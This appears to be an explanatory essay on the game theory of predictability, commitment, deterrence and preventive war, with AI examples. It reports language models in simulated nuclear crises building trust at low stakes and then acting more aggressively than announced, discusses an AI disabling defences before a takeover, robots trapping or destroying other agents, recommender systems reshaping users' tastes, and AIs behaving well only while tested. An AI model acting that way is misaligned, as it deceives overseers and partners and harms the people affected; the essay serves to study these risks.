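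B could also adopt a policy of sometimes daring against a driver that has committed to dare. If B does this with probability q, A's expected payoff from committing is 5 − 14q. When q is above one in seven, this is less than the 3 that each driver gets when both swerve, so A has no reason to commit if it would otherwise get 3. The same calculation applies if A doesn't know which opponent it will meet. Committing to dare gives A an expected payoff above 3 only if more than six in seven of its possible opponents will swerve.

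This is a version of the measured punishment that Oesterheld suggested for greedy programs. It works only if A can forecast it, because B loses by carrying it out. If A commits anyway and B dares one time in seven, B's expected payoff is −0.43, compared with 1 if it always swerves. An agent that picks the best response at each moment would swerve, so it wouldn't deter A. B's best protection may therefore be to make it predictable that it won't reward bullying.

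### Can rivals agree on a safer game?

A and B could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an expected payoff of 3. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 without the agreement, and both reject it. Even a player that expects less has a reason to claim it expects 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for agreements that make both players better off without requiring them to agree on how the original game would have gone.

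Making crashes less harmful could leave both drivers worse off. If a crash gave each driver −2 instead of −9, daring would be less risky, and in the mixed equilibrium each would dare two times in five instead of one time in six. They would crash in 16% of games, and each driver's expected payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. To avoid this, the agreement has to improve the results without changing the incentives.

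In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing whatever A does. B would never concede in the ordinary game, because B always gets more by swerving. But the two get a total of only 6 when at least one of them swerves, so they can gain if B concedes and they share the 8.

A and B agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the two notes determine what they do. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for example, B swerves and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve.

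| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each old payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better in any situation, so a player who would have dared in the old game should write "dare" in the new one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six but now expects a payoff of 3.83 instead of 2.67. Neither player does worse in any cell than in the matching cell of the original game, so neither has a reason to refuse the new game, even if both expect the other to back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a safe Pareto improvement.

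The argument assumes that the players would treat the two games alike and that both can bind themselves to act on the notes. It also needs a source of extra money. Players with no option like conceding may be able to sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such contracts make safe Pareto improvements possible in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses promises that others can verify afterwards, which is easier than reading an agent's policy in advance. It applies the idea to two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice.

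### Does it pay to seem mad?

With the original payoffs, B does better to swerve if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that A will dare. So a reputation for erratic behaviour might be enough to make B swerve. This is the logic of the "madman theory", promoted by US president Richard Nixon, which holds that leaders can coerce foreign rivals more easily if they seem mentally unstable.

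In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2021) carried out the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others. She tested whether such a reputation deters attacks using 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders for up to a year. She also studied 759 disputes that had already begun, to see whether the country under pressure gave in or responded with threats or force of its own.

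The results mostly contradict the theory. According to McManus's corrected figures, other countries were much more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to be targeted as leaders with none. When leaders with a strong reputation started disputes themselves, their targets resisted more often. A slight reputation seemed to help only leaders whose countries had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power.

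The finding about deterrence is the more reliable of the two. It held up when McManus changed the measure of madness, the sources and the sample. But 12 of the 20 observations that most influence it involve Saddam Hussein. Leaders may also seem mad because they are already heading for a conflict, although McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before and controlled for recent disputes. The finding about resistance rests on only about 14 disputes started by leaders with a strong reputation for madness, and it disappears when she averages reputations over five or ten years.

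McManus suggests that seeming mad backfires because an erratic leader can't make a believable promise of peace. A threat works only if the target expects to be left alone after giving in. Suppose B thinks A will dare one time in three. B's expected payoff is 0.33 from daring and 2.33 from swerving, so B swerves. But if B thinks A might attack even after B swerves, and such an attack would be as bad for B as a crash, then B does better to dare once the chance of attack exceeds about 18%. The man in Schelling's story who took a drug to make himself immune to threats didn't face this problem, because he made no demands of his own and only wanted the robber to leave.

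In Payne's simulated crises, Gemini 3 Flash adopted a madman strategy, writing that it was using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. It did what it had announced only half the time, compared with 72% to 75% for the other two models, and opponents rated it "not credible" more than twice as often. It won four of its twelve games against other models, the fewest of the three. One model's results can't show that unpredictability caused its poor record, since Gemini may have played worse for other reasons.

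The most successful model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, won eight of its twelve games by being unpredictable only when the stakes were high. It did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the conflict reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its earlier reliability made the later deception more effective, but an agent can't keep doing this with partners who remember being deceived.

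### Do people take advantage of cautious self-driving cars?

Pedestrians and drivers play a version of Chicken whenever someone wants to cross a busy street. People usually hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a self-driving car will always brake, they can step out without fear. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to predict that this would slow self-driving cars down in cities and could make them less attractive to passengers, though it might also make streets better for walking.

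In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had made its cars more assertive because excessive caution caused problems in busy traffic. This fits Millard-Ball's reasoning, but it doesn't show how often people deliberately took advantage of the cars, since an overly cautious car can get stuck at a junction even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

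A car can be more assertive without being less predictable. It might always stop for a person who is already in the road but take its turn at a junction instead of waiting for everyone else. Pedestrians can then rely on it for their safety, and other drivers can't count on it to give way whenever they push in.

### What should an agent reveal?

As a rule of thumb, an agent should reveal evidence that it is reliable and conceal information that would help others steal from it or coerce it. Bobble should let Alice verify that its AI won't take her savings, but it has no reason to show her the AI's passwords. Similarly, buyers can prove they can afford a house without revealing the most they would pay for it.

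Revealing some facts both helps an agent and makes it easier to exploit, as when inspectors confirm a country's strength but also find its weak point. In such cases, the agent can let others learn only the odds of its actions, or use the conditional disclosure or secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

An agent that would yield to threats faces a harder problem, because its silence may reveal that it would yield. If every agent that would hold firm proves it, others will assume that the rest would yield, just as the attacker in Miller and colleagues' example inferred from silence that the castle was weak. Passwords are easier to protect because reliable and unreliable agents alike keep them secret, so others learn nothing from a refusal to reveal one.

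## Why would an agent want other agents to be predictable?

Alice wants to forecast what Bobble's AI will do because one decision depends on it. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala gives a more general reason, which is that planning is easier when other agents are predictable. It is harder to see where an action will lead when more parts of the world affect each other. Go is harder than chess partly because each turn offers more moves and one stone can change the game in ways that are hard to foresee.

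Other agents quickly multiply the possibilities a planner has to consider. If a rival might answer each move in any of three ways, a planner who looks ten turns ahead has to consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of answers to a single plan, but only one if it knows each answer in advance. Almost every goal takes some planning, and computing power saved on planning can be used elsewhere. Sotala therefore counts simplification among the convergent instrumental goals, which serve almost any other goal.

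### Is a simpler world a goal of its own?

Sotala's examples are mostly about people. Programmers hide details behind layers of simpler commands, homeowners buy insurance that on average costs more than it pays out, and builders put up houses that keep indoor conditions steady. He also quotes a 1995 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass, who noted that people put their glasses back in the same place and eat dinner at the same time so that they don't have to think about either.

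The first reader to comment on the post objected that other motives explain many of these examples. People may buy insurance because they dislike risk. Suppose someone has $10,000 and a one in ten chance of losing $9,900, and she values money in proportion to its square root. She would pay up to $1,719 for full insurance, although her expected loss is only $990. This calculation doesn't include the effort of planning. Because habits save effort, the reader saw them, and the whole drive for predictability, as part of a broader drive for efficiency. Sotala replied that these were good points.

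His one example from AI is also weak. He suggests that AlphaGo, a Go program, gives up points to reach simpler positions, but he told the same reader that he had only seen people say this and couldn't cite a source. Even if computation took no time or effort, a program designed only to win, by any margin, would give up points for a safer position.

The efficiency objection makes the proposal less original but no less relevant. An agent that simplifies the world only to save effort still has a reason to want predictable neighbours. But it will compare simplification with other ways of saving effort, such as buying a faster computer or asking its neighbours what they plan to do.

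Sotala also allows for an exception. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. In general, an agent that handles complexity better than its rivals has a reason to preserve it. Such an agent would like to predict others easily while remaining hard for them to predict.

Sotala also doesn't assume that an AI would simplify the world by destroying things. An AI that wanted to take over could learn how the world works from existing human research, and destruction would replace that world with one nobody had studied. People usually simplify their surroundings by adding things, such as houses and insurance contracts. Sotala suggests a way to exploit the drive. People could build defences that make their own response very hard to model. An AI might then have to disable these defences before attempting a takeover, which would reveal its intentions.

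### What would an agent with random desires do?

An agent may benefit from predictable surroundings without trying to get them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

To find out what an agent would choose, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, whose desires are unknown. Her desires assign a score to every "world", or way things could turn out. He draws these scores at random. Each world has the same average score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's score is independent of the others. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected score.

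Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He measures this with the magnitude of an act's probabilities,

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the worlds that the act might bring about. A lower magnitude means that the act leaves more to chance.

| Possible outcomes of the act | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| One, certain | 1 |
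| Two, at 90% and 10% | 0.91 |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 |
| Three, equally likely | 0.58 |

The bias arises because averages are rarely extreme. One die shows a six one time in six, but the average of two dice is six only one time in 36. Similarly, an act with a certain outcome gets the score of one world, while an uncertain act gets an average of several. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score of an act has standard deviation σ‖P‖. An act that leaves little to chance is therefore more likely than the others to be the best, and more likely to be the worst.

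In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three acts. She picks the one that leaves least to chance with a probability of about 38%, the middle one with 33% and the one that leaves most to chance with 29%. Without any bias, each probability would be 33.3%. The acts in the table, which have one, two and three equally likely outcomes, give almost the same probabilities (37.5%, 32.4% and 30.1%).

The bias disappears when there are only two acts, because Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, however uncertain one of them is. So if she can only remove a rival or leave it alone, his result gives no reason to expect removal. With many acts, the bias can be larger than in his illustration, but no act can have more than a 50% chance of being Sia's favourite. To be her favourite, an act must beat every alternative, and it beats any single one only half the time.

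Even when the bias applies, it concerns acts rather than rivals, and removing a rival may leave a lot to chance. Suppose an attempt to remove a rival succeeds 60% of the time, while a trade with the same rival goes as planned 90% of the time. If each act has only two possible outcomes, the magnitudes are 0.72 for removal and 0.91 for trade, so the bias favours trade. Gallow similarly argues that if Sia is very disruptive, keeping herself alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

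Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second may also count against removing a rival, because Sia can't trade with a rival she has destroyed. All these results assume that Sia's desires are random, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument. He thinks it is a fair concern that training an AI for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task.

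### What do agents learn when predictability earns the reward?

Some researchers have trained agents to prefer predictable surroundings using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a model of the situations it has met since the current game began, and its reward for each new situation is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that situation. A situation with a probability of 50% earns −0.69, and one with 1% earns −4.61.

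The agent can earn more by staying in familiar situations, or by changing the world so that later situations resemble each other. For example, a robot standing outdoors in changing weather could build a shelter. It would first have to go through unfamiliar situations, but once inside it would meet few surprises.

Agents learned several skills from this reward without ever receiving a game's score. In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows because a full board was unusual. It eventually played almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and simulated humanoid robots learned to fall less often. The results are averages of six training runs for the games and twelve for the robots. Agents rewarded for novelty instead did worse, and some of those robots learned to jump off a cliff.

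These agents were trained to seek predictability and gained skill as a by-product, whereas Sotala claims that an agent with an arbitrary goal would come to want predictability. In one experiment, though, Berseth and colleagues added the reward for avoiding surprise to a task's own reward, and the agents learned the task faster, which suggests that predictability can serve other goals. But the researchers had picked settings where things go wrong even if the agent does nothing, and where most surprises are bad. They expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little changes unless the player acts.

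In another test, enemies chase the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end. When rewarded only for low surprise, the agent didn't find the room. With an added bonus for exploring, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first to have much less later. It escaped the enemies but had no way to remove them.

An agent that wants to see only familiar things can also just stop looking. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to prevent this by rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world, including the parts out of view. Their method, IC2, uses the reward

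r = −KL(current belief ‖ average belief so far),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent has always known that a particle sits in one place, the particle costs it nothing. If it has just watched the particle visit four places in turn, once each, the reward is −ln 4, or −1.39. So the agent gains by finding moving things and stopping them.

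The researchers tested IC2 in three settings. In the first, particles moved around one of two rooms, and the agent could stop them permanently by tagging them. In the second, monsters from Doom approached an agent that could only turn and shoot. In the third, a box bounced around a room, and the agent could freeze or trap it. For each method, they ran 50 test episodes after each of three training runs. Different rewards led to very different behaviour.

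| What earned the reward | What the agent tended to do |
|---|---|
| Familiar sights, as in SMiRL | Hide from the moving things |
| New information about the surroundings | Find the moving things and watch them |
| Beliefs close to the average so far (IC2) | Freeze the particles and the box, shoot the monsters |
| Familiar beliefs plus new information | Trap the box against a wall and let it keep bouncing |

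The agent in the last row may have left the box moving because the movement kept giving it information. How an agent treats something unpredictable can therefore depend on small differences in what it wants to know or keep constant. IC2 was trained to make its surroundings predictable, so its behaviour doesn't show that agents with other goals would do the same. The particles and the box also had nothing to trade, and the agent couldn't negotiate.

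Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots used such a reward in the same place, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others. A robot near living things might trap or destroy them too, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more. They didn't test either prediction. Cooperation may sometimes be the better option for the robot, because a neighbour that keeps its agreements may make the robot's surroundings more predictable than they would be with no neighbour at all.

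Wanting predictability can also make an agent worse at dealing with opponents. In *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization*, Suri, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained teams to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method, EMIX, adds a term for surprise to the goal of winning. Averaged over five training runs per battle, its success rate was the highest of six methods in nine of the twelve battles. Part of this result may come from a second change, which stops the agents from overestimating how well their actions will turn out.

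In a comparison test, adding SMiRL's kind of reward to the method EMIX builds on made little difference in most battles. But when three units faced four enemies, the success rate fell from 96% to 0.24%, and against five enemies it fell from 43% to zero. Outnumbered units may have to keep moving and changing formation, which would be hard to combine with a preference for familiar situations. Both methods trained units partly to reduce surprise, but "surprise" meant how much the state of the battle varied. Neither method measured how well a team could forecast its enemy.

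### Can an agent make its partner predictable?

In beach volleyball, a ball that falls between two teammates often causes confusion. A player who clearly steps back makes her teammate's next move easy to predict, because he now knows that the ball is his. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, use this example to explain a method called SILI, which trains an agent to influence a partner until the partner's strategy stops changing. The agent's reward is

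(1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward.

In most of the experiments, the stability reward is 0 if the partner seems to be using the same strategy as last time and −1 if it has changed. The agent never sees the strategy and has to infer it from their previous encounter. β was 0.5, so predictability was half of the trained objective.

In one of the seven simulated tasks used to test SILI, a fast car repeatedly has to pass a slow one before both reach an obstacle in the middle lane. If the fast car moves to the left early enough, the slow driver keeps to the right next time. Otherwise, the slow driver tries to cut the fast car off by moving into the lane the fast car last used. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision. In this case both drivers benefit, because neither wants to crash.

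The agent's behavior depends on the balance between the two rewards. In a simpler task, where the agent had to get close to a partner hidden at one of three places, it learned to keep the partner still when β was at least 0.4. It did best at the task with β between 0.4 and 0.8. At higher values, it kept the partner still but gave the task too little weight.

LILI, one of the comparison methods, also models how a partner responds to the agent's behaviour, but it is rewarded only for the task. It is therefore a better test of whether an agent will come to favour predictable partners without a separate reward for doing so. In one task, a speaker uses signals to tell the agent where to go. The signals keep the same meaning if the agent makes a detour to pass near the speaker. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 encounters and then became good at the task. LILI began making it after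 about 1,250, but its task reward dropped and it stopped.

LILI's training didn't preserve its influence over its partner, even though that influence would have helped it in the long run. This counts against the idea that any agent with a goal will learn to control its partners. A more capable planner might have recognised that keeping this influence was worth the short-term loss.

The researchers also trained an agent that knew its partner's true strategy. In the task with three hiding places, and in another with a robot arm, it did about as well as SILI without needing to keep the partner's strategy fixed. An agent that knows what its partner will do has less reason to change the partner's behavior. This is some of the most direct evidence that openness about a strategy can replace control over it. This doesn't always hold, though, because SILI did better than the informed agent in the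 task with the speaker.

The partners in these experiments followed fixed rules and had nothing to gain by resisting. A real partner that noticed the influence might demand something in return. Wang and colleagues planned to study people later, and acknowledged that they needed more research on how to stabilise a person's behaviour.

An agent can also help its partners by making itself predictable. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewards agents for behaving as their teammates expect. An agent loses more reward the further its observation after acting is, on average, from what nearby teammates would have predicted. It doesn't have access to their predictions, so it estimates them using its own model and the part of their view it can see. If a teammate is closest to a goal and heads for it, the others can look for a different one. If a teammate unexpectedly runs away from a goal, the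 others can infer that an opponent they can't see may be nearby.

The evidence that this improves teamwork is mixed. In a task where three agents had to occupy three places, agents that earned only the task reward scored 139.07 on average. A simpler version of ELIGN, based on an agent's own expectations, scored 155.88. The standard errors were 13.63 and 5.11, so the 12% difference could easily be due to chance. In a task where agents had to mislead an opponent, the same version scored 69.91, while agents without the added reward scored 93.60.

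For competitive tasks, Ma and colleagues also tried the opposite, rewarding agents for defying their opponents' expectations. This reward gave the best results in all but one of those tasks, which fits the earlier conclusion that it pays to be predictable to partners and unpredictable to rivals. But in both versions the researchers built the preference into the reward, so the agents didn't discover it for themselves.

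### Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a website shows each user. A common worry is that they make users more predictable, because a system can get more clicks by changing what people like than by learning what they already like. This can only happen if what people see changes their tastes and the system learns that changing them brings more clicks.

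Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the cooking videos she sees and 40% of the political ones, but a month of only political videos would raise her click rate on them to 90%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always shows her cooking, while one that maximises clicks over a year shows her politics. At one video a day, the second system averages 0.2 fewer clicks a day than the first for 30 days and then 0.3 more, so it breaks even on day 50. By then it correctly predicts whether she will click 90% of the time instead of 60%, even though its objective didn't include making her predictable.

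The example shows that rewarding long-term clicks could make users predictable as a by-product. But such a system benefits from users' reliable interest, not from predictability itself, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the site nothing.

The volleyball-style experiments support the claim only weakly. SILI learned to stabilise its partners because half its reward was for doing so, while LILI, which resembles a system trained only for clicks, stopped trying. Their partners were also simple programs, whereas people change their tastes for many reasons that a website can't control.

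Better forecasts wouldn't prove the claim either, because a system can predict a user more accurately by collecting more data about her. A fair test would randomly assign people to different recommender systems. Researchers would then measure how well a separate model, with the same amount of data on everyone, could predict people's choices when no system was making suggestions. Until such a test shows a difference, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about systems that optimise long-term behaviour, and a weaker one about systems that optimise only the next click.

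### What can an agent do about another it can't predict?

The experiments and Alice's case together provide examples of five responses, each with its own cost.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more | Alice pays to test Bobble's AI | The other agent may hide what matters |
| Influence | A car moves over early, so the other driver keeps right | The other agent may resist or demand payment |
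| Confine | An agent traps a box against a wall | A confined partner can do less useful work |
| Avoid | Alice walks out | Both sides lose the gains from dealing |
| Remove | An agent shoots a monster | The attempt may fail, and success rules out later deals |

An agent can also accept the uncertainty, as Alice does when she trusts Bobble's AI without a test.

These responses can help or hinder each other. Confinement makes an agent easier to watch, but the agent may behave differently once free, just as an AI that recognises a test may behave well only until its release. Influence can make learning easier. For example, once SILI's partner had settled on one strategy, SILI had to learn only that strategy.

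The choice also depends on what the other agent has to offer. Suppose Alice believes that half of all AIs would steal. She still gains on average by paying for a test, whereas she gets nothing if she walks out. If she put Bobble out of business, she would also get nothing, and she would have to pay to do it. That could be better than walking out only if Bobble could still harm her after she left.

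## When is an unpredictable rival worth attacking?

Alice can escape Bobble by walking out, but an agent may be unable to get out of a rival's reach, just as a country can't move away from its neighbour. If the rival might attack, the agent has to choose between waiting and striking first.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two agents each decide whether to wait or attack without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the rival faces the same ones.

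| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 10 | −10 |
| Agent attacks | 6 | −4 |

Neither agent has a reason to attack a rival that is certain to wait, because peace has a payoff of 10 and a successful surprise attack has a payoff of 6. If the rival attacks with probability a, the expected payoff is 10 − 20a for waiting and 6 − 10a for attacking, so waiting is best only if a is at most 40%. At 50%, the expected payoff is 0 for waiting and 1 for attacking, so an agent that had to choose without knowing what its rival would do would attack.

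An agent that can forecast its rival's move does better, because it can wait if the rival will wait and attack if the rival will attack. When the chance of attack is 50%, its average payoff is 3, before subtracting the effort of forecasting. Forecasting therefore beats a blind attack if that effort lowers the payoff by less than 2. A forecast is worth most, 2.4, when the chance of attack is 40%. At 95% it is worth only 0.2, so an agent that is almost sure its rival will attack has little reason to check.

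At 50%, an agent without a forecast attacks a peaceful rival, leaving it with −10 instead of 10. The rival should therefore be willing to give up as much as 20 to make itself easy to forecast, ten times what the agent would give up for the same forecast. A hostile rival never gains from a forecast, and it loses 10 if the agent would otherwise have waited.

Inspection also takes time. If a hostile rival has a chance z of striking before the agent finishes, a free inspection has an average payoff of 3 − 3z, which still beats a blind attack when z is below two-thirds.

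### Is uncertainty alone a reason to strike?

In this game only the average chance of attack matters. Suppose one rival attacks with a known probability of 30%. A second is equally likely to never attack or to attack 60% of the time. The agent knows less about the second rival, but the average chance of attack is 30% for both, so it should wait in both cases.

Becoming harder to predict can protect a rival. If the agent is 90% sure that a rival will attack, striking first beats waiting by 5. If the rival then hides its plans so well that the agent puts the chance of attack at 50%, that advantage falls to 1. But the same secrecy endangers a rival that the agent had thought only 10% likely to attack, because striking first now beats waiting. So unpredictability does the most harm to agents that others would have trusted.

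Uncertainty becomes dangerous when something else lowers the chance of attack that an agent can tolerate. That limit is

g / (g + l),

where g is what the agent gives up by attacking a peaceful rival, here 4, and l is what it saves by not waiting for a hostile one, here 6. If a surprise attack left the victim with −100 instead of −10, l would be 96 and the limit would fall from 40% to 4%. Few agents could convince a stranger that their chance of attacking was below 4%, so a rival that nobody could inspect would be in danger even if it was probably peaceful.

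The threat of retaliation, the usual remedy for distrust, also fails when a single loss ends the game. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. However often they expect to meet, neither can rely on tit for tat, because a dead man can't retaliate. But attacking a peaceful rival may be just as irreversible, while an agent that waits can still attack later if it survives.

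Writers on war distinguish two kinds of first strike. An attacker strikes pre-emptively because it expects the other side to attack very soon, and preventively because the other side may become dangerous later. Mutual fear can lead to pre-emptive attacks, and a rival's growing power can lead to preventive ones.

### Can fear feed on itself?

In Schelling's best-known illustration of mutual fear, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot for the same reason. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could fall victim to this kind of "multiplier" effect, in which each player's fear adds to the other's.

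The example above can produce such an effect if agents differ. Suppose 30% of them always attack. Another 15% are more vulnerable and would get −16 instead of −10 if a rival surprised them, so they attack when the chance of an attack is above 25%. The remaining 55% have the payoffs in the table. If everyone knows these figures but can't tell who is who, the vulnerable agents attack, because 30% is above their limit. This raises the chance of an attack to 45%, which is above the remaining agents' limit, so they attack too. If only 24% always attacked, the other 76% could stay at peace with each other.

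Fearon, however, thinks it far-fetched that two states that both prefer peace would fail to reach it only because they couldn't coordinate, since they can talk. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued in 1989 that Schelling's dynamic does not exist between rational adversaries.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel later showed in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008) that very slight uncertainty can be enough to end peace. In their model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to stay at peace. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth and stays peaceful only if that estimate is above some cutoff. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the other's is a little higher or a little lower, so it faces roughly even odds of an attack. Peace survives only if staying peaceful is the better choice even at those odds.

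For two equally armed groups, this means that

value of lasting peace − payoff from a surprise attack > payoff from a simultaneous war − payoff from suffering a surprise attack.

The left side measures how much the group would lose by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side measures how much it would gain by pre-empting a hostile one. If the two groups knew exactly what peace was worth, and knew that they both knew it, peace would be possible whenever the left side wasn't negative. With the payoffs in the table, and 10 as the value of lasting peace, the left side is 4 and the right side is 6. Because the left side is smaller, peace breaks down even if each group's estimate of that value is almost perfect. It would survive if peace were worth more than 12, or if better defences limited the loss from a surprise attack to less than 8.

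In this model, adding weapons can either encourage or discourage attack. Suppose both sides arm, and the payoff falls from 6 to 4 for a surprise attack, from −4 to −6 for a simultaneous war, and from −10 to −18 for the victim of a surprise attack. Attacking a peaceful rival is then less attractive, but waiting is now best only if the chance that the rival attacks is below one in three. If the weapons were so destructive that any war left both sides with −100, whoever began it, waiting would be best unless the rival was certain to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their paper doesn't test the explanation against data.

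Fear can also make a rival back down, as in the game of Chicken. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggression provokes aggression when the losses from fighting are small and the side that moves first has a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects an attack has more reason to hold back. An agent that seems dangerous may therefore scare off one rival but provoke another that would gain more by moving first.

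### Why would rivals that can bargain fight?

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some deal to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and fighting would do each 10 worth of damage. Each therefore expects 40 from war, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Fearon argues that an explanation of war between rational states has to show what stops them from agreeing on such a split, and he finds two explanations convincing.

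One reason states go to war is that a state may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. The Russians badly underrated the Japanese army, and Japan, like the strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, could not safely prove its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

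The other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides know of a good deal but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Suppose that whichever country strikes first in the territorial dispute wins 70% of the time. Each can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a surprise attack, so neither will settle for less than 60, but there is only 100 to divide. No split is stable if the first striker's advantage (here 40 percentage points) is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war as a share of the prize (here 20%). This is true even if both countries know everything about each other, including each other's next move.

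Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. In July 1914, European leaders strongly believed in the advantages of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. If the first striker won 55% of the time, each country would need at least 45. A deal would still be possible, but the range of acceptable splits would be only half as wide as it would be without a first-strike advantage.

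### Why attack a rival before it becomes dangerous?

A rival that is growing stronger creates another commitment problem. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for two years. A war costs each of them 20, and the winner takes all the income from then on. The declining state would win 80% of the time this year, but only 20% next year. If it attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. If it waits, it can get at most this year's 100, because next year it would expect nothing from a war (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0) and the rising state would have no reason to leave it anything. The declining state therefore attacks now, since even the rising state's best offer is worth less than war.

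The rising state expects only 20 from this war, so it would rather hand over this year's 100 and half of next year's, which would leave it with 50 and the declining state with 150. But it can't bind itself to hand over next year's half once it is strong. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack by its rival.

Making the rising state easier to predict would not help here, because the declining state attacks on the basis of a correct forecast. A commitment would help, and so would less certainty about the future. If the declining state thought there was only a one in four chance that power would shift, it could expect up to 145 from waiting, slightly more than the 140 from war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which states estimate coming power shifts from past and present strength. Commitment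 problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build a superintelligence. He argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one of them succeeds, mainly because of commitment problems. The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but the others would have to trust it to keep that promise. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, but by the definitions above, attacking to stop a rival from getting a decisive technology later is preventive war.

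Power often shifts because a state decides to arm, and it may be able to hide that decision. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails if other states can see perfectly whether a state is arming, because the threat of preventive war deters it from doing so. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

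An invented example shows how such attacks can hit mostly innocent targets. Suppose a powerful state loses 20 points by striking a rival, and 100 if the rival finishes a weapon. If the state never struck, every rival would arm, and if it always struck, arming would waste money. So both sides randomise, as Alice and Bobble do, and rivals arm 20% of the time, the rate at which the state expects to lose as much by waiting as by striking. If the state can't tell which rivals are arming, four out of five that it attacks are not. If it lost only 5 points by striking, rivals would arm only 5% of the time, and 19 out of 20 targets would be innocent.

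Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government said that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles. Iraq could therefore have gained enormously from being believed. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles either, but the invasion went ahead. An inspection protects a peaceful state only if its rival will accept the result and would rather not attack a state that isn't arming. The case fits the theory, but one case can't show how much uncertainty contributed to the decision to invade, and historians still argue about the other motives.

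### Why might a peaceful rival refuse inspection?

After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran than about the American response if he refused weapons inspectors. Inspections that could convince the United States he had no banned weapons might also show Iran that Iraq was easy to attack.

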